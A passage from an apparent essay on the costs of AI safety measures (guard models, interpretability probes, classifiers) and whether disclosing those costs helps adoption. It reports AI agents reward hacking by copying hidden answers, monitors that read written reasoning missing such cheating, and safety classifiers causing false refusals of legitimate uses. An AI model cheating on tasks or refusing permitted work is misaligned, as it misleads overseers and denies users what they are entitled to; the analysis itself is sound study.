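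Guard models avoid most of these refits because they read text. Their disadvantage for small developers is the running cost. A guard model with 4 billion parameters adds about 6% to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter model that handles the same text, but 50% to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model. Developers who serve a small model to save money therefore face the largest percentage increase in compute from the same free classifier, unless they check only part of their traffic.

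### Would fuller accounts discourage adoption?

Leike argues that high development costs discourage investment in alignment even without competition, and that competition makes every kind of alignment tax harder to bear. So a company that sees a $500,000 estimate beside an overhead of 0.001% may decide that it can't afford the method.

But the company would have had to pay the $500,000 anyway. Disclosure lets it learn the cost before it starts, and perhaps choose a prompted model or an open release instead. Disclosure would do harm if companies read the figure and gave up on monitoring. This seems most likely when no cheaper method can detect the same problem, as with reasoning that a model doesn't write out. A developer publishing a large build cost could reduce this risk by also stating how much of the work others can reuse.

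Partial figures can also make alternatives look too expensive. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect an AI agent cheating on its task, for instance by copying a hidden answer. It calls judging outputs with a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive", and illustrates the scale of the problem with an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. A small prompted model could read them all for about $96,000 at 2,000 tokens each, or $4.8 million at 100,000 tokens each. A large AI company might accept either cost after a serious incident, though a more capable judge would cost many times more.

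A probe might not use less compute for that job, since the original model would have to read the old transcripts again unless someone had saved the activations. Even on new runs, a cascade would save less compute than usual if cheating is common. Goodfire found cheating in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, so a probe that caught every case and passed it to a language model for confirmation could cut the language model's work by half at most. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the comparison, also reports that its probes catch cheating missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. That would be a reason to adopt the probes even if they saved no compute.

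The opposite prediction is that full accounts would help by keeping teams from running out of money and directing effort to reusable tools. Some evidence suggests that companies build such tools when they repeat the same work. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time he wrote his essay, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

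Anthropic has done something similar with testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. It built an automated system, compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. The system should make each later round of testing less expensive, but Anthropic's stated motive was to prepare for more sophisticated attackers, including government-backed teams.

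Neither company needed public accounts to do this, since both could see their own costs. Publishing them would mainly help outsiders, such as a small developer deciding whether to build, or a funder choosing between another dictionary and better tools for refitting existing ones. Full accounts seem more likely to help adoption than to discourage it, but this conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives and a handful of cases. Asking teams which methods they rejected, and what they thought those methods would cost, would provide better evidence.

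Even a complete account of compute would leave out several of the reasons developers give.

| Reason for hesitating | Example | Does a compute total show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Anthropic's first classifiers | Yes |
| Engineering time | Long prompts in Google's probe training | Only indirectly |
| False refusals | Anthropic's first classifiers | No |
| Delay to users | Goodfire's objection to a second language model | No |
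| Doubtful benefit | Dictionaries at Google DeepMind | No |
| Slower releases | Nine months to align GPT-3 | No |

False refusals may be the most commercially damaging of these. Leike points out that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and that less restricted competitors became more widely used. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. If the restrictions did drive users away, a safeguard that used no compute could still have been too expensive for OpenAI.
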